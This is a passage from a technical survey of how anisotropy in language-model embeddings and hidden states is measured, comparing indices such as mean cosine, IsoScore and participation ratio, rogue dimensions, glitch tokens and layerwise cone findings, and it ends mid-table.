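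The score also depends on the vectors' lengths. Stretching the cone's vectors from length 1 to $\sqrt{768}$, the length that normalisation gives hidden states, lowers the score from 0.49 to less than $10^{-8}$, although the angles stay the same. When Rudman and colleagues rotated one cloud by 120°, its score rose from 0.445 to 0.673. Marbut and colleagues showed that the score can also change greatly when the eigenvectors' signs, which are arbitrary, are flipped.

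Rudman and colleagues found that the score changes with an offset, but Marbut and colleagues found almost no change. They reported a score of 0.994 for a 100-dimensional cone with a mean cosine of 0.51, against 0.999 for an even ball. One possible reason for their result is that standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean before it projects the data, which would have removed the offset.

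### Effective rank and IsoScore

An effective rank condenses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the second-moment matrix, or of the covariance matrix if the mean is removed first, into one number. The most common version is the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $k$. For unit vectors and an uncentred matrix, the ratio equals one divided by the average squared cosine. That average is 1/768 in the uniform cloud, about 1/4 in the cone and almost 1 in the two clumps, so the participation ratios are 768, about 4 and just over 1.

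The alternative is the exponential of an entropy. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives this form, with $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

The entropy form of effective rank is never smaller than the participation ratio, and it gives more weight to the many small eigenvalues, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes. For the cone, half of the eigenvalue total lies along the shared direction and the other half spreads over 767 directions, so the entropy form gives 55 and the participation ratio gives 4. Applying the entropy to the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, gives 708, so a reported effective rank means very little without its formula.

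Rudman and colleagues built IsoScore to measure only the spread. It takes the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix, rescales them as a list to length $\sqrt d$, measures how far this list is from $(1,\dots,1)$, and maps the distance to a number between 0 and 1. Working through the algebra of these steps gives

$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{centred}}-1}{d-1}$$

IsoScore is the centred participation ratio on a different scale. It is 1 for the uniform cloud, 0.999 for the cone and 0 for the two clumps.

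All these indices read too low on small samples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give the size of the error. If the data contain every coordinate but only $P$ vectors, their rule reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

The extra term comes from pairing each vector with itself. A sample of 1,000 vectors from the uniform cloud has a participation ratio of about 434 instead of 768, and a sample of 100 has a ratio of about 88. Chun and colleagues correct the error by averaging only over pairs of distinct vectors.

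*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) addresses the same problem with IsoScore\*, which blends the covariance of a small batch with that of a much larger sample. In a 768-dimensional test where the true value was 0.86, plain IsoScore fell far below it when the batch was not much larger than the dimension, while IsoScore\* came close with 700 vectors. By the rule above, plain IsoScore would be about 0.44 with 700 vectors.

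Even on large samples, mean cosine, participation ratio and IsoScore cannot distinguish embeddings spread uniformly over the hypersphere from embeddings in equal, tight clumps at both ends of every coordinate axis. In 768 dimensions, both arrangements have a mean cosine of 0, a participation ratio of 768 and an IsoScore of 1.

### Local density and intrinsic dimension

Measures based on neighbours can detect clumps. The simplest is the share of other vectors whose cosine with a given vector exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the share is 0 in the uniform cloud, 0 in the cone and one half in the two clumps. The result depends on the threshold, though. At 0.4, every vector in the cone counts as a neighbour of every other, so the cone would look like one large clump.

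Marbut, Chandler and Wheeler (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of a Transformer's Latent Space Geometry*, divide the space into cells and compute a patchiness index from ecology, $1+V/m^2-1/m$, where $m$ is the mean number of vectors per cell and $V$ is the variance. The index is about 1 for vectors scattered at random over equal cells, and about 128 for two clumps that fill two of 256 equal cells. Their cells are unequal, though, because the algorithm fits them to the data. Dense regions may therefore get more and smaller cells, which would even out the counts and hide some of the clumping. When they tried to correct for cell volume, almost all the densities became zero, because volumes shrink so fast in high dimensions. They also warn that the number of cells can change the result dramatically.

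Intrinsic-dimension estimators ask how many directions a vector's neighbourhood extends in. One of them, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is locally constant in $D$ dimensions, the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-D}$, which leads to the estimate

$$D=\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

An estimate of local dimension reveals almost nothing about how the points are arranged globally. The true local dimension is 767 for both the uniform cloud and the two clumps, provided the clumps extend a little in every direction on the sphere. It is 766 for the cone, because the fixed angle to the shared direction removes one dimension. The estimate can also miss unequal spread. Rudman and colleagues tested a related estimator on two-dimensional clouds, and it returned 2 even when one direction had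 75 times the variance of the other. On evenly spread data, it underestimated the dimension by more as the dimension rose. Chun and colleagues note that TwoNN is often highly sensitive to noise.

| Index | Uniform | Cone | Two clumps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Anything that balances around the origin |
| Partition-function score, eigenvector shortcut, unit vectors | 1 | 0.49 | 0.65 | Which departure caused a low score |
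| Participation ratio, uncentred | 768 | 4 | 1 | Whether an offset or unequal spread lowered it |
| Entropy effective rank, uncentred | 768 | 55 | 1.1 | The same |
| Participation ratio, centred | 768 | 767 | 1 | The offset, and clumps that balance in every direction |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.999 | 0 | The same as the centred participation ratio |
| Share of vectors with cosine above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Structure at any other scale |
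| Intrinsic dimension, exact | 767 | 766 | 767 | Offset, distant clumps, unequal variances |

### Removing the mean first

Centring turns the cone into an even cloud in the 767 dimensions perpendicular to the shared direction, which raises its participation ratio from 4 to 767. The two clumps already have mean zero, so centring does not change their unevenness. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from uncentred values alone, while centred values alone would make the cone look almost perfectly even.

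Rudman and colleagues argue that the literature has drawn wrong conclusions from brittle metrics, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the point. Part of this criticism follows from how Rudman and colleagues define isotropy. They define it as equal variance in all directions around the mean, so any index that changes with the mean automatically fails their first test. But the mean's offset from the origin still matters for attention. In the simplified model where attention compares unit hidden states directly, the cone halves the effective inverse temperature, and IsoScore does not reflect this.

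The criticism applies more strongly to studies that subtract the mean vector, recompute the mean cosine and report that the vectors have become evenly spread. Subtracting the mean vector pushes the mean cosine towards zero even if the vectors remain unevenly spread. The mean cosine may not reach zero, because cosines ignore length. For example, if a tenth of the vectors have length 9 in one direction and the rest have length 1 in the opposite direction, the mean vector is zero but the mean cosine is 0.64.

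Embeddings are now commonly centred before their directions are compared, as in the nearest-neighbour tests in *Kronecker Embeddings*. Centring is harmless for keys in a model without RoPE, because a vector shared by all keys cancels in the softmax. For other uses, it is best to report both the offset and the centred spectrum.

### Counting vocabulary items or occurrences

An ordinary average over the rows of an embedding table gives a very rare word as much weight as "the". Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, report that "the" makes up about 5.9% of the words in large English corpora and the word "isotropy" about 0.0000035%. They propose weighting both the mean and the covariance by word frequency $p(w)$, so that the mean of the word vectors $v_w$ becomes $\sum_w p(w)\,v_w$.

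Counting each row of the embedding table once or weighting it by how often its token occurs can lead to opposite conclusions, because word vectors tend to group by frequency. Suppose a table has 100,000 rows, of which 99,000 are spread uniformly over the sphere. The other 1,000 belong to common words that make up 80% of running text, and their vectors form a cone with a mean cosine of 0.5. If each row counts once, the average unit vector is close to zero and the mean cosine over the whole table is 0.00005. If rows are weighted by frequency, the mean cosine is $0.8^2\times0.5=0.32$.

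Yokoi and colleagues tested how well measures of unevenness predict performance on a sentence-similarity benchmark, using original and post-processed versions of three families of static word vectors (one fixed vector per word). The rank correlation with benchmark performance was 0.04 for the unweighted mean cosine and 0.83 for a frequency-weighted symmetry score. Whitening, which removes the mean and equalises the variance in all directions, raised the benchmark score of the GloVe vectors from 46.2 to 52.2 without frequency weights and to 66.9 with them. The benchmark does not test attention, so these results do not show that frequency weighting is always the right choice.

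A measure of unevenness should weight tokens the way the softmax being analysed sums over them. In attention, the softmax sums over keys from the tokens in a text, so common words should count as often as they occur. A sample of hidden states from real text already has this weighting. The output softmax sums over the whole vocabulary with one term per item, so an unweighted average suits the output embedding table.

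### Rogue dimensions

A few coordinates can determine nearly every cosine. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ into each coordinate's contribution, $u_iv_i/(|u||v|)$, and averaged each contribution over 500,000 pairs of hidden states from Wikipedia text. They call the dominant coordinates "rogue dimensions". The hidden states of all four transformers they tested have 768 coordinates.

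| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The other 767 together have a typical length of only about 21, so this one coordinate sets the direction of most vectors. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the mean cosine, it was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model they tested.

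A rogue coordinate can be a common offset, an unequal spread or both. If it is large but nearly constant, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, and the ranking of pairs stays the same. If it varies a lot, it also determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the top coordinate and recomputing the cosines from the other 767. The new cosines explained 2.8% of the variation in the original ones in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT, but 82% in GPT-2's last layer.

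Standardising deals with both cases by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate contributes the same 0.13% of the average squared length. This brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost all layers, but not in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates also had extremely high variance.

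However, the effect of standardising depends on the choice of axes. If the two clumps lie along a single coordinate axis, standardising shrinks that coordinate and magnifies the small scatter in the rest, and the participation ratio rises from 1 to 768. If they lie along the diagonal $(1,1,\dots,1)$, every coordinate has the same variance, and the participation ratio stays at 1. Machina and Mercer similarly point out that whether outlier coordinates exist can depend on the basis.

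A coordinate that dominates the cosines does not necessarily dominate the computation. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosines hardly changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to the cosines and its effect on the predictions was smaller. Query and key matrices can also shrink such a coordinate, so a high cosine between two hidden states does not imply a high attention score.

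## Measurements of embedding tables

Researchers can measure a language model's input and output tables without running any text through it. Many models use a single matrix for both, which is called tying. In a tied model, learning to predict the next token therefore directly changes the vectors that enter the first layer.

### A shared shift

Early measurements were of static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe. Mu and Viswanath found that the length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. If the vectors have similar lengths, the mean cosine between them is roughly the square of that ratio, or about 0.03 to 0.25. The vectors were still unevenly spread after the mean was subtracted, because most of their remaining squared length lay in about 8 of 300 dimensions.

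*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) found that the rows of the embedding table in transformer language models had drifted in a common direction but were almost evenly spread around their shifted centre. Biś and colleagues attribute the drift to the softmax, whose gradient pushes every row except the correct token's in the same direction at each training step. If they are right, a theorist can subtract one vector, the common offset, and treat the remainder as roughly uniform. For vectors like Mu and Viswanath's, the theorist would need the covariance as well.

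### Six input tables

*Kronecker Embeddings* compares the input tables of six models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters. It measures anisotropy by the length of the mean row and also reports the mean cosine before centring. The last column below is a rough estimate of row length, calculated as the length of the mean row divided by the square root of the mean cosine. The estimate would be exact if all rows in a table were equally long.

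| Model | Tying, as the paper lists it | Length of the mean row | Mean cosine | Implied row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | tied | 21.99 | 0.05 | about 100 |
| SmolLM2-135M | tied | 2.18 | 0.45 | about 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | tied | 0.35 | 0.13 | about 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | tied | 0.26 | 0.06 | about 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | untied | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2 to 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | untied | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

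The paper concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about sixty times as anisotropic as the next model, Llama-3.2-1B, but this leaves out SmolLM2-135M, against which the ratio is ten. More importantly, the index grows with the scale of the table. Multiplying every row by ten makes the mean ten times as long without changing any angle. GPT-OSS-120B has a mean cosine of 0.05, the fourth highest of the six models, which suggests that its index is high because its rows are very long.

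The normalisation before the first attention step removes a common scale, so the cosines matter more here than the lengths. In the simplified model where attention compares the rows directly, SmolLM2's offset would cut the effective inverse temperature by 45% and GPT-OSS-120B's offset would cut it by 5%. *Kronecker Embeddings* suggests, as a plausible guess, that tied embeddings, a large vocabulary and long training together pulled GPT-OSS-120B's rows in one direction. Gemma-3-1B also has tied embeddings and a larger vocabulary, yet its mean row has a length of only 0.26, although it trained on fewer tokens.

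The two untied tables have the lowest mean cosines, which fits Machina and Mercer's finding that Pythia's untied input tables are nearly even. *Kronecker Embeddings* also cites Lopardo and colleagues (2026), who found that a tied matrix resembles the output tables of comparable untied models more than their input tables. The offset in a tied input table may therefore come mostly from its role as an output table. However, the six models also differ in size, data and tokeniser, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tying.

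The same probe found that variants of a word clump together. For 20 test words, the paper centred each table and looked up the five nearest rows. On average, 46% of these neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. The figure was 68% for the two word families that gave the cleanest measurements, and almost zero for a random table. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, all five neighbours of "run" were variants of "run", and "running" and "runner" did not appear. Neighbour rank does not measure how tight these groups are, but a head with identity matrices could not easily separate such near-duplicates.

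### Reading attention heads through output vectors

An offset in the output table doesn't change a model's predictions, but it can mislead people who use the output vectors to interpret the model. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) encountered this problem with GPT-2 small, which has a tied table, in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*.

They found that the output vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean vector. The mean of the normalized vectors therefore has a length of at least 0.518, so the average cosine between pairs is at least about 0.27.

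Yamagiwa and colleagues describe what an attention head reads or writes by listing the tokens most associated with it. The head's query, key, value and output matrices each span a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional hidden space. The method projects every token's output vector onto one of these subspaces, ranks the tokens by the length of the projection, and uses the top tokens as the description.

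With raw vectors, this ranking largely follows vector length. Across all 144 heads and four matrices, the average rank correlation between a vector's length and the length of its projection was 0.73. Many of the longest vectors belong to very rare tokens, so these tokens would fill the descriptions whatever the head does. Centring alone lowered the correlation only to 0.61. Rescaling every vector to length one changed it to −0.39, and centring before rescaling gave −0.15.

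To choose between the last two options, Yamagiwa and colleagues used the bias $b$ that GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds to every last hidden state. The dot product of $b$ with a token's output vector $e_t$ shifts that token's score by the same amount in every context, so the model rarely generates tokens for which it is very negative. A good preprocessing step should preserve this information. Rescaling the raw vectors almost destroyed it, but centring them first preserved it.

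Splitting each vector into the mean $\bar e$ and a remainder $r_t$ suggests why:

$$\frac{e_t\cdot b}{|e_t|}=\frac{\bar e\cdot b}{|e_t|}+\frac{r_t\cdot b}{|e_t|}$$

$\bar e\cdot b$ is the same negative number for every token, but dividing by vector length makes it less negative for long vectors than for short ones. Long vectors also tend to have the most negative $r_t\cdot b$, so the two effects work against each other and make the ordering less clear. Centring removes $\bar e\cdot b$, and rescaling can't change the sign of $r_t\cdot b$.

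The order of the two steps therefore matters for any analysis that takes cosines with output vectors. The detailed evidence comes from one small model and depends on the assumption that tokens with low generation probability are less interpretable.

### Frequency, length and undertrained tokens

A token's frequency affects the length and direction of its embedding. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Okumura, 2024) splits the vocabularies of RoBERTa-base and BART-large into frequent, medium and rare tokens and computes a partition-function score for each group. A score of 1 means the embeddings are evenly spread.

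| Table | Frequent 30% | Medium 50% | Rare 20% | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.694 | 0.501 | 0.315 | 0.504 |
| BART-large | 0.851 | 0.668 | 0.515 | 0.751 |

Rare tokens score as the least even group in both tables, though the score cannot separate the effects of length, offset and spread. Removing the mean and the ten dominant directions nearly erased the differences between groups in RoBERTa (0.64, 0.64 and 0.60), but doing the same to BART did not improve its summaries after fine-tuning.

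The rarest tokens barely occur in the training text, because developers usually build the tokeniser separately, often from different data. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Such "glitch tokens" can cause garbled output when they appear in a prompt. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed that they can be found from the embedding tables, because undertraining leaves a different trace in each.

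Every training step updates every row of the output embedding table, because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary. The rows of tokens that are never the correct answer receive similar updates and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused and measure each token's cosine distance from that average. In the input table of an untied model, a row receives no gradient unless its token occurs in the training text. Weight decay shrinks such a row towards zero, and without decay the row keeps its small initial length, so its length alone is enough to identify it.

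In the open model OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data are public, these indicators tracked how often a token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo then prompted the model to repeat each token, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. The test confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens, including 175 of the 993 that the indicator ranked as most suspicious. Across the other models, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, but the count was much higher in a few, such as Gemma 2B with 3,161 out of 256,000.

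These groups are too small to explain the shared shift. If 1% of the rows pointed in exactly the same direction and the rest were uniform, the mean cosine of the table would be 0.0001. The tokens also contribute almost nothing to ordinary attention, because they hardly ever occur in text. In an untied input table, the row of a token that never occurs in training keeps its random initial direction, because weight decay only scales the row. Normalisation restores the row's length when it enters the first attention layer. The tokens that the model never learned therefore fit the uniform assumption best.

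The location of glitch tokens depends on the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) recounts that Rumbelow and Watkins, who first documented them in 2023, found them near the centre of the embedding cloud in GPT-2 and GPT-3. A later detector, GlitchHunter, searches for dense clusters instead. In GPT-2 small, however, Yamagiwa and colleagues found glitch tokens among the longest output vectors and also among some short ones, and the link between length and rarity remained after centring. A centred vector's length is its distance from the centre, so closeness to the centre does not reliably identify glitch tokens. Rare tokens also tend to have long rows in GPT-2's tied table but short ones in untied input tables.

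### Smooth surfaces and local dimension

Instead of assuming that embeddings are uniform on the sphere, theories often make the weaker assumption that they lie near a manifold, a smooth surface of lower dimension. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption on the input embedding tables of four models by counting how many tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a smooth $D$-dimensional surface, the count grows like $r^D$, so a plot of its logarithm against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $D$. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. A second test allows for a fiber bundle, a more flexible structure whose dimension may fall as the radius grows, so only a rise in slope is evidence against it.

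| Input table | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The counts of flagged tokens are weaker evidence than they look. Robinson and colleagues use a significance level of 0.001, which, applied to each token without correction, would flag about 50 tokens by chance in each of the GPT-2 and Pythia tables and 32 in each of the other two. They state that their reported p-values account for multiple testing. The smallest ones, between $5\times10^{-9}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$, are the strongest evidence, because they stay at about 0.01 or below even when multiplied by the number of tokens. One real violation is enough to rule out a smooth surface for the whole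 table, but it is little evidence about the other tokens.

The test is valid only up to a radius that depends on how sharply the surface may bend, and Robinson and colleagues estimated that radius by inspecting plots. A rejection can therefore result from a real corner or just a tight curve. The test also uses distances between raw rows, so differences in length affect the result as well as differences in direction.

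The spread of local dimensions is more informative for attention. In GPT-2's table, a quarter of tokens have a small-radius dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more. An even spread would give every token about the same value. If the rows had equal lengths and attention compared them directly, the number of tokens within a given distance would be the count that Hayase and Karakida use to find the critical inverse temperature. Tokens with different local dimensions would then need different values of $\beta$ to stand out from their neighbours.

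Robinson and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on context and output length, irregularities in the table persist into the outputs of almost all transformers. They expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to give less stable responses, but leave the experiments to future work.

### Geometry shared across model sizes

Some of the unevenness is shared between models. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) computed the cosines between all pairs of the same 20,000 tokens in models of different sizes within a family, then correlated these cosines across models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 family and low in Gemma 2. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output tables, the output tables matched closely but the input tables did not. Instruction tuning hardly changed the pattern,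 with correlations near 1 between base and tuned versions.

A correlation does not change if all cosines in one model rise by a constant or shrink by a constant factor. A common offset changes the cosines of evenly tilted vectors in this way, so two tables could match perfectly even if one has a mean cosine of 0 and the other 0.5. The result concerns which tokens are close to which others, so the size of the shared shift has to be measured separately for each model.

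Lee and colleagues also expressed each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and found that the weights were similar across models for most tokens. The similarity was zero for a few tokens, which they suspect are undertrained, with rows still close to their random starting values.

Their measure of local dimension counts the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 Medium, it ranged in their examples from 508 for "56", whose neighbours are other numbers, to 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours have little in common. A purely random cloud scored 611 on the same measure, so much of the apparent reduction comes from the method, which weakens their conclusion that the embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. The ordering is a firmer finding. Numbers, years and car brands form coherent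 groups, and their neighbourhoods have fewer dimensions than random ones.

The shared geometry of output tables extends to the hidden states. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the output tables of two models, then used it to transfer steering vectors from one to the other. Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could steer the 8-billion-parameter model.

### From the table to the first attention layer

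How much an input embedding table determines attention depends first on how the model encodes word order. If a model uses RoPE and adds no position vector, the hidden state entering the first attention step is the token's row in the table. Each vocabulary item then has one first-layer query and one key per head before rotation, and an analyst can compute these from the table, the normalisation and the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ without running any text. The table alone is not enough, because the matrices and the rotation both change how an offset in the embeddings affects attention.

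GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each row before normalising, so the same word starts from different points on the sphere at different positions in the text. The position vector turns a short row further than a long one, an effect that the cosines between rows do not capture.

From the second layer on, the hidden states also contain information from other tokens. *Kronecker Embeddings* tracked this change in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained for the paper, by counting how many of the ten nearest neighbours of each of 48 probe words belonged to the same word family. The share fell from 28% in the table to 16% after the second layer, although larger models may behave differently. The neighbours of "nation" included "world" and "population" in the table, and "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks" two layers later.

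## Measurements of hidden states, layer by layer

Most researchers have measured hidden states by pooling tokens from many texts and averaging the cosine over pairs drawn from the whole pool. Attention only relates tokens of the same text, and the average cosine over pairs within a text can differ a lot from the pooled average.

In many recent models, the vectors that enter the first layer share a common direction only weakly. *LLaCO* (2026) reports mean cosines between 0.016 and 0.030 for the input tables of eight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If such a model has a large offset in later layers, it comes from the layers themselves, or from frequent words that share a direction and make up most of a text.

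### The narrow cone

The claim that hidden states occupy a "narrow cone" goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh ran sentences from sentence-similarity benchmarks through BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older model with recurrent layers instead of attention) and kept words that occurred in at least five contexts. The average cosine between randomly drawn words was well above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply towards layer 12.

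A mean cosine of 0.6 between pairs of hidden states still allows a fairly wide spread. If the vectors are otherwise evenly spread, each one lies about 39° from the shared direction. In the simplified model where attention compares unit hidden states directly, this shared direction would reduce the effective inverse temperature to 40% of its original value. The steep rise in mean cosine at the top matters least for attention, because no attention layer takes the output of layer 12 as input.

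Ethayarajh also found that words in the same sentence were more alike than random words in BERT, but not in GPT-2. This suggests that GPT-2's offset is mostly the same for every text. The comparison is loose, though, because it measures each word's cosine with the sentence average but uses a baseline computed from pairs of words.

Later work narrowed the claim. Timkey and van Schijndel's rogue coordinates account for nearly all of the mean cosine in GPT-2's last layer. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Xingyu Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that hidden states were evenly spread within small clusters or low-dimensional surfaces, but not across the whole cloud. Researchers still disagree about whether a transformer's hidden states have to form a cone.

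### Is the cone unavoidable?

One explanation of the cone is that the softmax keeps pushing the output vectors of rare vocabulary items in a common direction. If this were the only cause, models that read characters or bytes should largely lack the cone. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot measured mean cosines in several such models and found a clear offset from zero in at least one layer of each. The offsets seemed larger in the models that both read and predict characters or bytes.

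Speech models showed the same pattern, with a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. Several image transformers also had a clear offset, but MiT's embeddings were close to evenly spread and ViT had a low mean cosine in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which have no attention, had a mean cosine near zero. ResNet-50 was an exception, so the cone can occur without attention, as ELMo had already shown.

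Godey and colleagues tested what an attention layer does before training by feeding 16 sequences of 512 random tokens to one BERT layer with random weights. They added the same vector $b$ to every input and gradually increased its length. At every length, the outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs. Attention also became sharper when $b$ was long, but changed little when it was short.

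The sharpening is consistent with the result that a cone lowers the effective inverse temperature, because the set-ups differ. BERT normalises after each attention step, so nothing rescales $x+b$ before attention here. The attention score then contains the term $(W_Q b)\cdot(W_K x_j)$, which varies with $j$ and grows with the size of $b$.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether layers with a longer average hidden state have a higher mean cosine. They found no significant correlation for GPT-2, HuBERT and a few other models, and concluded that anisotropy does not always come from a shared drift. This inference looks weak, because directions with a positive mean cosine always share an offset. The length of the average hidden state also depends on the lengths of the individual hidden states, which change with depth.

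They acknowledge that they correlate factors without proving causes. They propose that training favours sharp attention and produces it by pushing queries and keys along shared directions.

Machina and Mercer use the Pythia models to argue that the cone is avoidable. They computed the mean cosine over all pairs instead of a sample, using about two billion tokens for Pythia-6.9B. In that model's last layer, the mean cosine was 0.14, so a typical vector lies about 68° from the shared direction. Occurrences of the same token had a mean cosine of 0.50.

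They trace this result to the learned gain $g$ and bias $b$ of the final LayerNorm. Suppose that the normalised vectors are evenly spread before these two act on them. The mean cosine afterwards is roughly

$$\frac{|b|^2}{|g|^2+|b|^2}$$

A bias 0.4 times as long as the gain would by itself give a mean cosine similarity of 0.14. The bias stayed short relative to the gain in the large Pythia models but not in the smallest ones.

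The checkpoints also show that training does not steadily produce a cone. In Pythia-70M, the last layer's mean cosine rose sharply during the middle third of training and kept rising more slowly afterwards. In Pythia-410M, it fell for the first two thirds, rose, and fell again. Machina and Mercer argue that the softmax's pushes partly cancel while hidden states point in many directions, but reinforce one another once the states favour one direction. They do not settle what causes a model to make this shift.

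| | Godey and colleagues | Machina and Mercer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Text, character, speech and image transformers | Pythia, with three other language models for the output tables |
| Data for hidden states | Validation sets | Text from the training corpus |
| Index | Mean cosine of sampled pairs | Mean cosine of all pairs, and a partition-function score for the tables |
| Basis of the verdict | A clear offset in at least one layer | The last layer and the tables |
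| Cases that do not fit | MiT and ViT | The middle layers of Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B |

The two findings conflict much less than the papers' titles suggest. Pythia-6.9B has a high mean cosine in its middle layers, so it would count as anisotropic by Godey and colleagues' standard. The mean cosine falls sharply only in the last transformer layer and the final normalisation. Machina and Mercer refute the claim that the *last* hidden states must form a cone, but no attention layer takes those states as input. The hidden states that attention layers do take as input fit Godey and colleagues' findings better.

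Neither paper isolates a cause. Machina and Mercer suspect that separate input and output tables help, but they ran no ablation. GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate tables and resembles Pythia in design and data, yet its output table was clearly less even than Pythia's. They mention another model with separate tables that was less even than GPT-NeoX-20B.

Both papers also measured hidden states as they leave a layer, before the next normalisation. In models with LayerNorm, the learned bias at that step can cancel an offset as easily as add one. The mean cosine may therefore be high in Pythia's middle layers but lower in the vectors used to compute queries and keys.

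### Offsets shared by all texts, by one text, and by position

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden state at position $t$ of text $p$ into four parts:

$$h_{p,t}=\mu+\mathrm{text}_p+\mathrm{pos}_t+r_{p,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The vector $\mathrm{text}_p$ is the average of text $p$ minus $\mu$, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $r_{p,t}$ is the rest.

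Within one text, every token's hidden state contains the same $\mu+\mathrm{text}_p$. Attention does not depend on how this sum divides between $\mu$, which all texts share, and $\mathrm{text}_p$, which is specific to one text. Without RoPE, the sum cancels in the softmax on the key side, and on the query side it adds a fixed preference for some keys. The positional part differs from key to key, so it does not cancel.

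For a mean cosine, the split between $\mu$ and $\mathrm{text}_p$ matters a great deal. Apply the same split to unit vectors from many long texts of equal length. The mean cosine over the whole pool is $|\mu|^2$, while the mean cosine within a text, averaged over texts, is

$$|\mu|^2+\text{average of }|\mathrm{text}_p|^2$$

because the text parts average to zero. A pooled mean cosine can therefore only understate the offset that attention meets. Suppose that each of 1,000 texts forms a cone with a mean cosine of 0.5 around its own random direction. The pooled value is 0.0005, which looks perfectly even, but attention within each text works at half the inverse temperature. For the same reason, the 0.14 in Pythia-6.9B's last layer is a lower bound on the average within-text value.

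Real hidden states have text-specific offsets. In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found that the text parts of sequences had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 when the sequences shared a topic or came from the same document, and 0.10 when they were unrelated.

The positional part varied greatly between models. The table gives its size as the ratio of its largest singular value to that of the centred hidden states, measured on web text and averaged over layers. The last column estimates how many directions it occupies.

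| Model | How the model encodes position | Relative size of the positional part | Directions |
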